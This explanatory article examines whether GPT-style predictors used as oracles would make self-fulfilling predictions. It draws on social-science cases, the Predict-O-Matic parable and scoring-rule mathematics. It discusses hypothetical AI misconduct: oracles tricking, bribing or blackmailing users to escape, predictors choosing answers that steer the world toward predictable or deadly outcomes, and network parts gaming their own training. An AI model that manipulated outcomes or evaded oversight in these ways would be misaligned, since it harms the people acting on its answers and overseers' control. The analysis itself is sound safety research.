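# Would a GPT-style predictor used as an oracle make self-fulfilling predictions?

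## What is a self-fulfilling prediction, and why ask about it for GPT?

A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. The textbook example is a bank run. Suppose a forecaster whom every depositor trusts announces that a bank will fail within the month. The depositors withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. If the forecaster had instead announced that the bank was sound, the depositors would have left their money there and the bank would have survived, so that prediction would have come true too.

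AI developers train many systems to predict accurately. A system scored on accuracy can in principle improve its score either by knowing the world better or by giving answers that cause themselves to come true. Since about 2019, AI safety researchers have debated whether large language models, the text predictors behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have any incentive to give such self-fulfilling answers.

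The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using a fictitious bank as his illustration. His definition, quoted in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023), required a false belief whose effects make "the originally false conception come true". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) drops the word "false", because often there is no prior fact for the belief to get wrong. For example, if police attack a restless crowd and the crowd fights back, there may have been no fact beforehand about whether it was a violent crowd. Biggs asks instead whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. A bank run passes this test, but an eclipse forecast doesn't, because the moon's path does not depend on what astronomers publish.

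Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved wrongly think the belief simply reflected reality. The definition used here needs only the causal part, but this mistake explains why the problem is hard to spot. King and Mertens point out that when a prediction makes itself true, the person or machine that issued it gets no error signal, and the prediction looks like a success to anyone who checks the forecaster's record.

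The opposite is a self-defeating prediction, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". For example, a radio station announces that the beach will be packed, so everyone stays away.

A fixed point is a prediction that is still correct after people have heard it and reacted. The bank has two, "it will fail" and "it will hold". The beach has none if the station can only say "packed" or "empty" and everybody does the reverse. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a numerical example, a toy market built for an experiment. A company's profit equals 70 percent of what it would have earned with no forecast, plus 60 percent of the profit the forecaster published. Take a company that would have earned 6. If the forecaster publishes 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, and the forecast is wrong. A correct forecast x must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. The only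 correct forecast is therefore 75 percent above what the company would have earned with no forecast.

### How well documented is the effect?

The strongest evidence for self-fulfilling predictions comes from experiments that assign predictions at random. In an experiment they described in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at one elementary school that certain pupils, about a fifth of the total, were about to bloom intellectually. They had picked these pupils at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates. Biggs, reviewing the later experiments, puts the effect at about a third of a standard deviation under the most favorable conditions, which means that 63 percent of the favored pupils scored above the median of the others. The effect is modest, and outside experiments teachers' expectations are mostly accurate to begin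 with.

Bank runs are a weaker example of self-fulfilling prediction than their fame suggests. Biggs cites a study of the American panic of 1893 that found no apparent difference between banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened and banks that were unaffected. This suggests that runs did hit sound banks, but there is little evidence that they often caused those banks to fail. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed already differed from the survivors in their underlying condition.

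The best-known candidate for a self-defeating forecast comes from the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases (CDC, *Questions and Answers*, 2014). The whole epidemic ended with 28,610 reported infections, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017). *Ebola in West Africa* (Frieden and Damon, 2015) credits the projection with speeding up and enlarging the international response. Frieden and Damon both worked at CDC, which Frieden then directed, so they were judging their own agency's model. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) calls the number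 a gross overestimate and notes that it later became known as a "call to arms".

It is unclear how much of the gap the forecast itself caused. Some of the gap was not a forecasting error, because CDC had projected what would happen without further interventions or changes in behavior, and both occurred. Some of it was probably due to bad modeling. Chowell and colleagues show that cases in individual districts grew more slowly than the exponential curve the early models assumed. In Gueckedou, Guinea, where the epidemic most likely began, this was true even before any large-scale intervention. They still think the dire early estimates were likely the catalyst for the response.

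The two countries' outcomes also differed. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) reports that by December 27, 2014, Liberia had 8,012 reported cases against a projected 226,000, while Sierra Leone had 9,409 against a projected 7,600. There is decent evidence that the response saved people. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) estimates that treatment units alone prevented 2,244 cases in Liberia in little more than five weeks. It is plausible that the forecast prompted the response, but the evidence is mainly the judgment of people who were close to events, and nobody can quantify the forecast's effect.

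Election forecasts have had better tests, with conflicting results. In experiments for *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and lowered turnout. The voting took place in an economic game, not a real election, according to the Pew Research Center summary. In a blog post, *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”*, the researchers conceded that they could not say whether forecasts decided the 2016 presidential election.

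In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed real voters polls that indicated either a close race or a lopsided one. The voters revised their beliefs but their turnout did not change, though the researchers caution that this reading depends on assumptions about how much the polls moved those beliefs. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) do report an increase in turnout, in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. Even if forecasts do keep people at home, they could be self-defeating, if the favorite's supporters stay home, or self-fulfilling, if the underdog's do.

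A favorite example in finance is the formula for option prices that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. Traders adopted it, and market prices moved toward it. The example is suggestive at best, because it is hard to say whether it passes Biggs's test. A different formula might not have moved prices toward itself as well, since Black and Scholes's argument also showed traders how to profit from prices that departed from the formula's.

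Predictive policing is the example closest to machine learning. Since 2011 many American cities have used software that predicts where and when crime will be high. King and Mertens set out the critics' argument that the department sends extra patrols to the predicted place, the patrols record crimes that nobody would otherwise have recorded, and the prediction looks right even if the amount of crime hasn't changed. This is more an argument about a mechanism than a measurement of its size, but it is a reason to check whether any automated predictor's output affects the records that people later use to grade or retrain it.

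### Oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined oracles as a way to control a machine much more intelligent than people. Such a machine might have flawed goals and great power to pursue them. An oracle has a single output channel, with no robots or bank account under its control, and people decide what to do with each answer.

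The weakness is that people act on the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that wants to escape, and worry that it could trick, bribe or blackmail its users into releasing it. They also describe a milder problem that can arise even if the oracle doesn't want to escape. An oracle that names the share most likely to rise may lead investors to buy it, and so make the answer correct. They consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

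### GPT-3 as a predictor, and as an oracle

All this was theory about machines nobody had built. Then in May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. During training, a program takes a passage from a huge collection of internet text and gives the model the beginning. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be only part of a word). The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word the writer actually used, and repeats this process across the collection. To produce text, a user supplies an opening, and the software picks a next word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

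*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, argues that a model must learn a great deal about how the world works to predict text as well as people do, which is a reason to consult one about the world. The essay measures prediction error in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is reduces that to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Further gains are tiny and hard to get. Always choosing the right pronoun for a person named earlier saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt presumably saves even less. People manage about 0.7 bits, and the essay argues that to match them a model must pick up much of what the writers of the text knew about the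 world. Before GPT-3, this reasoning had felt "too much like a magic trick", according to the essay.

A model like that answers a question when the user can phrase the prompt so that a good answer is the most likely continuation. In 2020, people interested in AI safety noticed the resemblance to an oracle. One proposal was to give a future, stronger GPT the first line of an expert article on how to audit machine-learning models and let it write the rest. The idea came from a 2019 contest for the best questions to ask an oracle. *Training goals for large language models* later explicitly called this sort of use a kind of oracle AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argued that carefully prompting a pure predictor was the safest known way to get human-level work out of a language model, partly because prediction is a simple objective.

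Others doubted that the older theory applied at all. *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT* finds none of that literature's goals, deceptions or escape plans in GPT-3. This is a fair objection to much of the talk of escape, but it doesn't rule out self-fulfilling predictions, because a prediction can change the world even if the predictor has no goals.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

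The modest claim is that a prediction sometimes comes true because somebody made it. Whether this happens depends on how people respond to the prediction. If enough investors trusted a chatbot's remark that a share would rise, they might buy it and push the price up, regardless of how the developers had trained the model or what happened inside it.

Whether training rewards self-fulfilling predictions is a separate question, and the answer depends on which outcomes are used to grade the model. In offline training, the developers fix the data set before the model makes any predictions about it. A model trained this way on share prices from the 2010s cannot have influenced those prices. In online training, the model keeps learning during use, from outcomes observed after it made its predictions. If it publishes a prediction of tomorrow's share price, investors may react and change the price.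 When the model is then graded against that price, it scores better if its prediction moved the market towards the predicted value. GPT-3 learned to predict words from text that people had already written, which is the main reason to think its training did not reward self-fulfilling predictions.

The strongest claim is that the model itself aims at self-fulfilling answers. Here, steering means choosing an answer partly for its effect on the outcome, so that the answer scores better. An effect can be rewarded even when no one aims at it. Biggs gives the example of several homeopaths who hand out equally useless remedies. The most enthusiastic inspire the most confidence, so their patients feel a stronger placebo effect and come back, while more cautious colleagues lose business. The profession fills up with people who spread a false belief and profit from it, though none of them is deceiving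 anyone on purpose. Online training could likewise leave a predictor with a habit of giving self-fulfilling answers, without any internal plan to make them come true.

To show that a model steers the outcome, one would have to vary whether its answer can affect that outcome and see whether the answer changes for that reason. One participant in the discussion of *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* accepted that manipulative predictions could be a problem in principle, but saw no sign of them in the machine-learning systems of the time, such as the then-recent GPT-2. That observation does not guarantee that models trained in other ways will not make them.

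A myopic predictor optimizes only the accuracy of its current prediction. It would not give a poor forecast today to bankrupt an erratic company and make next year's questions easier. Similarly, in one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, the oracle's reward covers only its next answer, because a series of individually harmless answers might add up to a dangerous one. But a myopic predictor can still steer the outcome of the current question. In the toy market, it scores best by publishing 10.5, since that forecast will have no error. Only a consequence-blind predictor, which ignores every effect of its own prediction when choosing it, would publish 6, and it would miss the actual profit by 1.8.

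## What does the Predict-O-Matic parable argue?

In October 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, on the discussion forum LessWrong. The Predict-O-Matic is a machine that answers questions about the future, and its makers train it only to be accurate. An intern, an engineer, a mathematician and an economist disagree about what this training will lead to.

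In a commentary published two days later, Demski explained that he had found a story easier to write than an essay because characters can state a view confidently, without the caveats an essay needs. He was very uncertain about the subject and did not endorse any character's forecast. He mainly wanted to understand how such a system would behave, though the story reads like an argument about whether the machine will have terrible consequences. Shortly before, in *Partial Agency* (2019), he had also tried to understand why learning systems so often pursue a goal through only some of the means available to them. For example, a predictor changes its beliefs to fit the world, although changing the world to fit its beliefs would also reduce its error.

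### The intern: more than one answer would come true

The intern is afraid that the machine's answers will shape events. Nuño Sempere (2020) quotes the line "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise" in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*. The intern also worries, more precisely, that if several answers would each come true once the machine gave them, as with the bank, accuracy can't determine which one it gives. Something else must determine that, and nobody at the company has thought about what.

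The choice between self-fulfilling predictions can matter a lot. Sempere quotes a mathematical analysis of election polls in which the pollster corrects each forecast for its effect on voters. If the voters' response changes smoothly with the published percentage, at least one forecast will always come true without changing who would have won had the pollster published nothing. But there may be other forecasts that would be just as accurate and would change the winner.

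Demski did not think most machine learning works the way the intern imagines. Logical induction, a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, explicitly finds the fixed points and chooses among them, through an exhaustive search that requires a great deal of computation. He wrote that ordinary learning algorithms typically fail to guarantee a fixed point, rather than choosing one "somehow".

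In *FixDT* (2023), short for "fixed-point decision theory", he later worked out what a deliberate choice would involve. Let p be the probability that an agent settles on, and let f(p) be the event's actual probability once the world has reacted to p. The agent must pick a p for which f(p) = p, since any other value would be wrong once the world reacted to it. Among the values that meet this condition, it picks the one with the best expected results. For the bank, that would be "it will hold". So a preference settles the choice that the intern noticed was left open, and somebody has to supply that preference.

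Learning to make this choice is hard. Demski imagines a news network that publishes honest forecasts of the number of bank runs. Its reports influence depositors, and each week there are about 5 percent more runs than it forecast. If it forecasts 100, there are 105, so the reporters raise the next forecast to 105, and then there are about 110. "No runs" is also a fixed point, but a repulsive one, meaning that after any small departure from it the corrections lead further away, so experience would push an honest forecaster away from the good answer. Demski offered this as a reason for pessimism, not a proof. It suggests that the intern was right that accuracy doesn't determine the answer, but that the learning process may determine it without anything we would call a choice.

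### The engineer and the mathematician

The engineer replies that the machine stores probabilities of events, and that its answer to a question isn't really separate from the event it expects. The probability of the observation given the prediction is therefore the "probability of an event given that event", which must be one.

The engineer's equation is true but doesn't help much, because it holds for every event, even an eclipse, and so can't be used to tell whether an announcement has any effect. The probability that a bank fails, given that it fails, is one, but the probability that it fails, given that the machine has announced its failure, depends on the depositors. One reader took the engineer to mean that the machine would check each answer against the reaction it would cause, adjust the answer, and check again. On that reading, predictions that guarantee their own truth might be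 rare, while predictions that make themselves slightly more likely could be quite normal. Demski said only that he had meant "given" in the ordinary sense of conditional probability. He thought it was a critical question whether a system explicitly makes its prediction into a fixed point. That question can't be answered from the engineer's equation.

The mathematician looks at the training procedure instead. After each observation, it adjusts the machine so that its outputs become more like what actually happened. Unlike reinforcement learning, it does not search for outputs that will score well later, so nothing in it seeks out predictions that make themselves true. The machine may settle on one, but it could just as easily cycle between predictions or keep changing without a pattern. The radio station's beach reports cycle. After a crowded day the station says "packed" and everyone stays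 away, so the next day it says "empty" and the crowd returns. Demski's own comparison was to fashion. Neckties lasted a long time because it was common knowledge that they were in fashion, while other fashions die because everybody has adopted them.

Demski stood by the distinction the mathematician draws, which he called critical. But a machine trained this way can still make self-fulfilling predictions, and he gave an example in the discussion of a reply to his story. Suppose that someone often asks the machine what they are going to do, and often does what it predicts if they can see how. At first the machine predicts them as it would anyone else. Its predictions make their behavior a little more regular, and the next round of training picks up the regular patterns, especially those that worked best as suggestions. Their behavior then becomes more regular still. This process reaches a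 fixed point even though neither the person nor the training procedure is looking for one. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, posted a small mathematical model in which a learner that does not account for its own influence also reaches a fixed point.

### The economist: the reward for surprises

The economist first compares the machine to a decision market, in which people bet on what would follow from each possible decision, but later prefers the comparison with a prediction market. Traders in a prediction market buy contracts that pay, for example, a dollar if an event happens. They can profit by knowing something the others don't, or by causing something the others don't expect, and they profit more when the event is less expected. A trader who buys at 97 cents and makes sure the event happens gains 3 cents a contract, while one who buys at 2 cents and does the same gains 98. Assassination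 is the standard example of an event a trader might cause for profit. The economist adds that a trader could "flood the streets with jelly beans", or run a company into the ground while betting against it.

Demski later gave the argument a more definite form, using a predictor that contains no traders but many weighted hypotheses. After each event, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave that event, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Only performance relative to the other hypotheses matters. Now suppose that each hypothesis can also write messages into diagnostic logs, which the engineers read and react to. If one hypothesis's messages make the world more predictable for all the hypotheses, the others score better too, and it gains no relative weight. If its messages cause an event to which it gave 90 percent and the others gave 1 percent,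 its weight relative to theirs grows ninetyfold. In the long run, the hypotheses with the most weight would be those that make events as hard as possible for the rest of the predictor to foresee.

Demski thought the same thing could happen without any logs if the predictions themselves affect events, though that case is less clear. A commenter objected that a hypothesis in probability theory is static and cannot want anything. Demski agreed that "want" needed explaining. He meant only that hypotheses which happen to behave this way will tend to end up with more weight.

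The example also helps explain an apparent contradiction in the story. The economist expects upheaval, but in another passage the narrator fears that the machine will make the world monotonous, because monotony is easy to predict. Recalling Orwell's image of permanent oppression, the narrator reflects that "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome". Both outcomes can follow from a concern with accuracy. A system that could act to reduce its total error would have a reason to make the world duller. If the parts of a system are graded against each other, however, their competition favors surprises.

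People do respond to the incentive the economist describes. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica released a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock leading the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow, by 30 percent to 26. Sempere recounts from press reports that someone who claimed to have started the firm boasted about the publicity in a chat room for users of PredictIt, a political betting site. The price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and ended the day at 70. Kid Rock shared the poll and soon afterwards said he would take a "hard look" at running, so the poll may also have made the result it reported slightly more likely. A statement on the pollster's behalf denied any intention to move the market, and a political scientist who followed the case thought the main motive was to fool the press.

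The economist's argument is about people with betting accounts, whereas standard training gradually adjusts one neural network and does not reweight a population of rivals. Demski acknowledged this difference and, in response, pointed to the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that a large network works rather like a bag of smaller ones and that training strengthens the most successful of them. If that is a good description, and if the network's outputs can affect the data it is graded on, the economist's argument might carry over, though Demski did not show that it does.

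At one point the engineer turns the economist's idea into a general principle: a system that minimizes its error in one direction will maximize it in another. Demski called this a speculative conjecture he had thought of while writing, and said the engineer is trying to convince the boss by "making wild but impressive sounding conjectures". He did try to defend a weaker claim. If training gives part of the system credit for improving predictions but ignores that part's influence on events, the part benefits from events that make the current predictions bad, because it can then get credit for correcting them. This is weaker than an incentive to make the world unpredictable for everyone, and Demski said he didn't particularly trust this reasoning either.

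The story ends inside the machine, addressing a part of it as "a large cluster of connections which thinks strategically". The cluster sometimes makes the outputs less accurate for its own purposes, but the learning algorithm keeps it because the useful information it produces more than makes up for the loss. Unlike the danger the intern raised, this one doesn't depend on self-fulfilling predictions. Demski described it as a hint at gradient hacking, in which part of a network influences how training will change the network. Demski also meant the ending to convey, in part, that none of the characters had got it right. He agreed with Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, who had pointed out that the characters all discuss what training would produce in the limit and ignore its inductive bias, which is its tendency to find some networks rather than others that fit the data equally well.

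### Would the machine know that the prediction is its own?

The intern's worry seems to require a machine that takes its own answer into account. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that it would. He argued that a learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself just as it does in any other data. Its picture of the world may include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, whose predictions tend to be good, but nothing marks that object as special. Maxwell called such a machine a dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and world. He expected machines to be dualists by default, because singling out that object would take special code. He offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain clearly how a dualist machine might go wrong.

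He contrasted it with a famous stock analyst who believes that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realizes that a column saying so would make investors sell, and the shares would no longer be overvalued. So the analyst looks for a column that would still be true after people had read it. Maxwell argues that this search is an extra step, which a predictor won't take unless something makes it. In the toy market from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a machine that skips this step would publish 6 instead of 10.5.

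Maxwell's second argument, against the engineer, was that treating its own answer as a known fact would require the machine to have the answer before it had finished computing it, which would take time travel. That is too strong because, as Demski replied, a machine can become fairly good, though imperfect, at predicting its own output. Maxwell himself offered no guarantees if data about the prediction process reach the model while it is still making the prediction, and his exchange with Lukas Finnveden made clear that he did not have in mind a machine graded on events its own answers had influenced.

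Maxwell saw two possibilities when the answer to a question depended on the machine's own next prediction. The machine might simulate the Predict-O-Matic, which would simulate the Predict-O-Matic, and so on without end, which would be useless but not necessarily dangerous. Or it might use a cruder model of the Predict-O-Matic, based on its track record. If that record were bad enough, the machine might even predict further terrible prophecies, but it would not have selected that prediction for being self-fulfilling.

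Hubinger disputed the assumption that dualism is the default. He argued that machine learning favors simple models. If the training data contain enough information about the predictor that it has to model itself, it holds much the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its model of the world. A predictor that used the same machinery for both would be simpler, so training should tend to find it.

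Maxwell replied that a program doesn't automatically know how it works, any more than people understand neuroscience because they have brains. By Hubinger's reasoning, he said, the compression program zip should be able to shrink its own source code to almost nothing, because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger answered that zip was the wrong comparison because his argument depends on the simplicity of the trained model, not of the data. A model such as GPT-2 also has no separate, hand-written part that does the predicting, since training produces nearly all of it.

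Hubinger seems right about this, and it undermines the claim that a machine would need special code to connect itself with the object in its world model. But his argument doesn't establish the intern's conclusion. It applies only if the training data contain a good deal about the predictor. A machine could also use the same machinery twice without recognizing that the answer it is about to give is the one people will read. Maxwell compared this to assuming that all staplers work the same way without thinking they are all one stapler. Even if the machine did recognize its answer, something would still have to lead it to choose a self-fulfilling one. Hubinger and Maxwell did not reach agreement, and neither had experimental evidence.

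A commenter called Bunthut instead granted Maxwell's assumption that the machine is dualist. Suppose the machine has a simple model of "the metal box on your desk", in which the box always makes whichever self-fulfilling prediction leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. That depends on how much effort the owner puts into protecting the records, which depends on the box's answer, so the machine has to predict that answer. Several probabilities would come true if the box announced them. The less secure the digital records are, the more the owner will invest in paper, and the more paperclips they will need. The machine therefore predicts that the box will announce the lowest of the self-fulfilling probabilities. Announcing that probability makes it correct, so the machine gives it as its answer.

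The machine doesn't have to recognize the box as itself. As Bunthut put it, "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple," so it doesn't have to simulate itself in detail and avoids the endless regress.

The argument works if the machine holds the belief about paperclips, but Bunthut doesn't explain how it would acquire that belief. It's not obvious that ordinary evidence would lead a machine to this belief, but such evidence might not remove it either. *FixDT* describes the same difficulty in general terms. A hypothesis that pulls the answer toward one fixed point makes the same prediction at that point as the true hypothesis, so whatever happens next can't count against it. Bunthut showed that a dualist machine could get stuck in such a state, which refutes the idea that dualism makes it safe, but how likely a machine is to get there remains open.

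Maxwell gave Bunthut the prize. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), he also proposed a much more natural belief with a similar effect, that the Predict-O-Matic's predictions "always seem to come true". An accurate machine could easily learn this from its own record. In the toy market, a machine with this belief must find a published forecast and a profit that agree, and the only value that works is 10.5. The machine would then publish 10.5 without knowing that it was the forecaster. But this requires an algorithm that keeps revising the parts of its forecast until they are consistent.

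The endless regress can also lead to a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose that each simulated machine has less computing power than the one simulating it, until the innermost one crashes and publishes nothing. The machine one level up predicts a profit of 6. The next predicts what happens if 6 is published, which is 7.8, and the one above that predicts 8.88. Ten levels above the machine that predicts 6, the prediction is within 0.03 of the fixed point. (In the beach example, the predictions would alternate between "packed" and "empty".) Operators could produce the same sequence by accident if they kept asking the same question and let the machine see its previous answer each time.

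Maxwell did not think any of this was certain. When a commenter pressed him about a machine that has no information about itself but relies on a second, very accurate predictor, he conceded that correcting one part of a forecast might make another part wrong, so the search might never reach a consistent story. He still expected a good search to tend toward a fixed point, because a story in which the second predictor turns out to be right is among the most plausible.

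## Which answer does accuracy scoring reward when the answer changes the outcome?

Developers grade predictors with a numerical score, which usually ranks some predictions above others even when each would come true if made. It can even rank a prediction that doesn't come true above one that does. The intern in the parable noticed that accuracy gives no reason to choose between several predictions that would each come true, which is correct if accuracy only means being right.

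### Why honesty normally pays

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability against what happened. The most familiar one is squared error, or the Brier score. The event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the forecast. A forecast of 70 percent gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

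A scoring rule is proper if no report gives a forecaster a better expected score than reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than the squared difference, someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70 percent but only 0.30 for reporting 100 percent.

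Squaring the difference removes that temptation. If the event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for reporting something other than the true probability. The second is the event's unpredictability, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. If the forecast doesn't affect q, the second term is constant and the best report is p = q. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that developers train large language models on this score with the sign reversed.

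All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. Most later work on scoring rules makes the assumption without stating it.

### A forecast that helps cause the event

Suppose a trusted website publishes the probability p that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. People prefer to back campaigns that look likely to succeed, so a higher p raises the campaign's real chance. Say that chance is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, which rises from 30 percent when the forecast is 0 to 80 percent when it is 1.

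A correct forecast must satisfy p = f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and only p = 0.6 does. Substituting f(p) for q in the formula for expected squared error gives 0.3 − 0.1p, because the p² terms cancel. The expected error therefore falls as the forecast rises, so p = 1 gets the best score.

| Published forecast | Actual probability | Cost of inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
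| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

If the website forecasts 100 percent instead of the honest 60 percent, the campaign's chance of success rises from 60 to 80 percent. The forecast is then 20 points too high, which adds 0.04 to the website's expected penalty, but the event is also easier to predict, which subtracts 0.08. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 100 percent. The same arithmetic would apply if the event were a bank failure.

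The logarithmic score favors a less extreme forecast here, because it imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong. But the website still does best by publishing a dishonest forecast of about 82 percent, after which the campaign succeeds about 71 percent of the time.

### Does a correct forecast always exist?

The campaign has exactly one correct forecast, but social scientists once worried that many events have none. In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions can falsify them. Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in 1954 in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election polls. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that a correct public prediction exists if the quantities involved are bounded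 and people's response is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*).

For a single probability, we can prove without topology that some forecast equals the actual probability that results from it, provided the actual probability changes without jumps as the forecast moves from 0 to 1. The actual probability can't be below the forecast when the forecast is 0, or above it when the forecast is 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1.

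The radio station whose beach reports were always wrong could publish a probability of a crowd, p, instead of "packed" or "empty". If the actual chance of a crowd is then 0.9 − 0.8p, a forecast of 50 percent is correct, even though every listener reacts against the forecast. But if the chance of a crowd drops from 90 percent to 10 percent as soon as the forecast reaches 50 percent, no single forecast is correct.

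Finding the correct forecast is much harder than proving that there is one. Palacio-Vera notes that forecasters would have to know how everyone will react, including how much people will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief gives a different correct answer. The existence result also doesn't hold in every model. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studied a model of a whole market economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

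*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters who may randomize can always achieve calibration, even when people's responses jump abruptly. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 50 percent chance happen half the time, and likewise for other percentages. In the beach example with the sudden drop, the station could pick at random each day between 50 percent and slightly under 50 percent. The beach is crowded nine times in ten after the lower forecast and one time in ten after the higher one, so a forecast of "about 50 percent" is right on average. A listener who noticed the tiny difference could predict the crowd much better than the station does. Still, the theorem covers a wide range of tests of the forecasting record, and the paper shows how to learn such forecasts from data about as efficiently as in ordinary machine learning.

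### Which correct forecast scores best?

When several forecasts would each be correct if given, none is penalized for inaccuracy, and their expected squared errors differ only in the unpredictability of the outcome, q(1 − q). Squared error therefore favors the fixed point nearest to certainty. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who helped write the 2023 paper, discuss this effect in an Alignment Forum post on oracles.

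Oesterheld and colleagues give a numerical version of the bank run, in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run and depositors react. If the AI publishes p, the probability of a run becomes f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all correct once published. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The 60 percent forecast therefore scores worst, while the other two get the same score, even though the bank will probably survive after one and probably fail after the other.

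The tie disappears once dishonest forecasts are allowed into the comparison. If the newspaper announces a run as certain, the chance of one is 94.6 percent and the expected error is 0.054. The best reassuring forecast is about 3 percent, which leaves an 8 percent chance of a run and an expected error of 0.078. Announcing a run therefore scores best, even though it makes a run very likely. This result depends on small details in how depositors respond to forecasts, which someone choosing a scoring rule would be unlikely to check.

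Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, a fixed point that lies between other fixed points never scores best among them. For a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring fixed point is always the highest or the lowest. Squared error and the logarithmic score treat the two outcomes alike, so they favor whichever of these is closer to certainty, but a rule that treats the outcomes differently can favor one particular outcome.

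Accuracy scoring can reward a forecast that leads to a terrible outcome if that outcome is easier to predict. Suppose that doctors treat a patient only if the published chance of survival is above 20 percent, and that half of treated patients survive but only 1 percent of untreated ones do. A forecast of either 50 percent or 1 percent would be correct if published. The first has an expected squared error of 0.25 and the second of about 0.01, so the second scores much better, even though it leads doctors to withhold treatment and the patient almost certainly dies. The second forecast is also honest, so a check of the forecaster's record would find nothing wrong.

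Hudson and Treutlein write that because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile machine. The narrator of the parable fears the same monotony, and the formula supports the direction of that worry. How far a predictor could push the world that way depends on which outcomes its answers can bring about, and for most questions that range is narrow. A predictor also has a choice of smooth fixed points only if, somewhere on the scale, raising the forecast by one point raises the actual probability by at least one point. Bank runs plausibly meet this condition, but most events that people ask a chatbot about probably don't.

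### How dishonest is the best-scoring forecast?

The campaign example might be unusual. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that strictly proper scoring rules can fail to deter manipulation when the forecast is about a yes-or-no event. Oesterheld and colleagues studied how general this failure is. They assume a forecaster who knows the response function f and picks the report with the best expected score.

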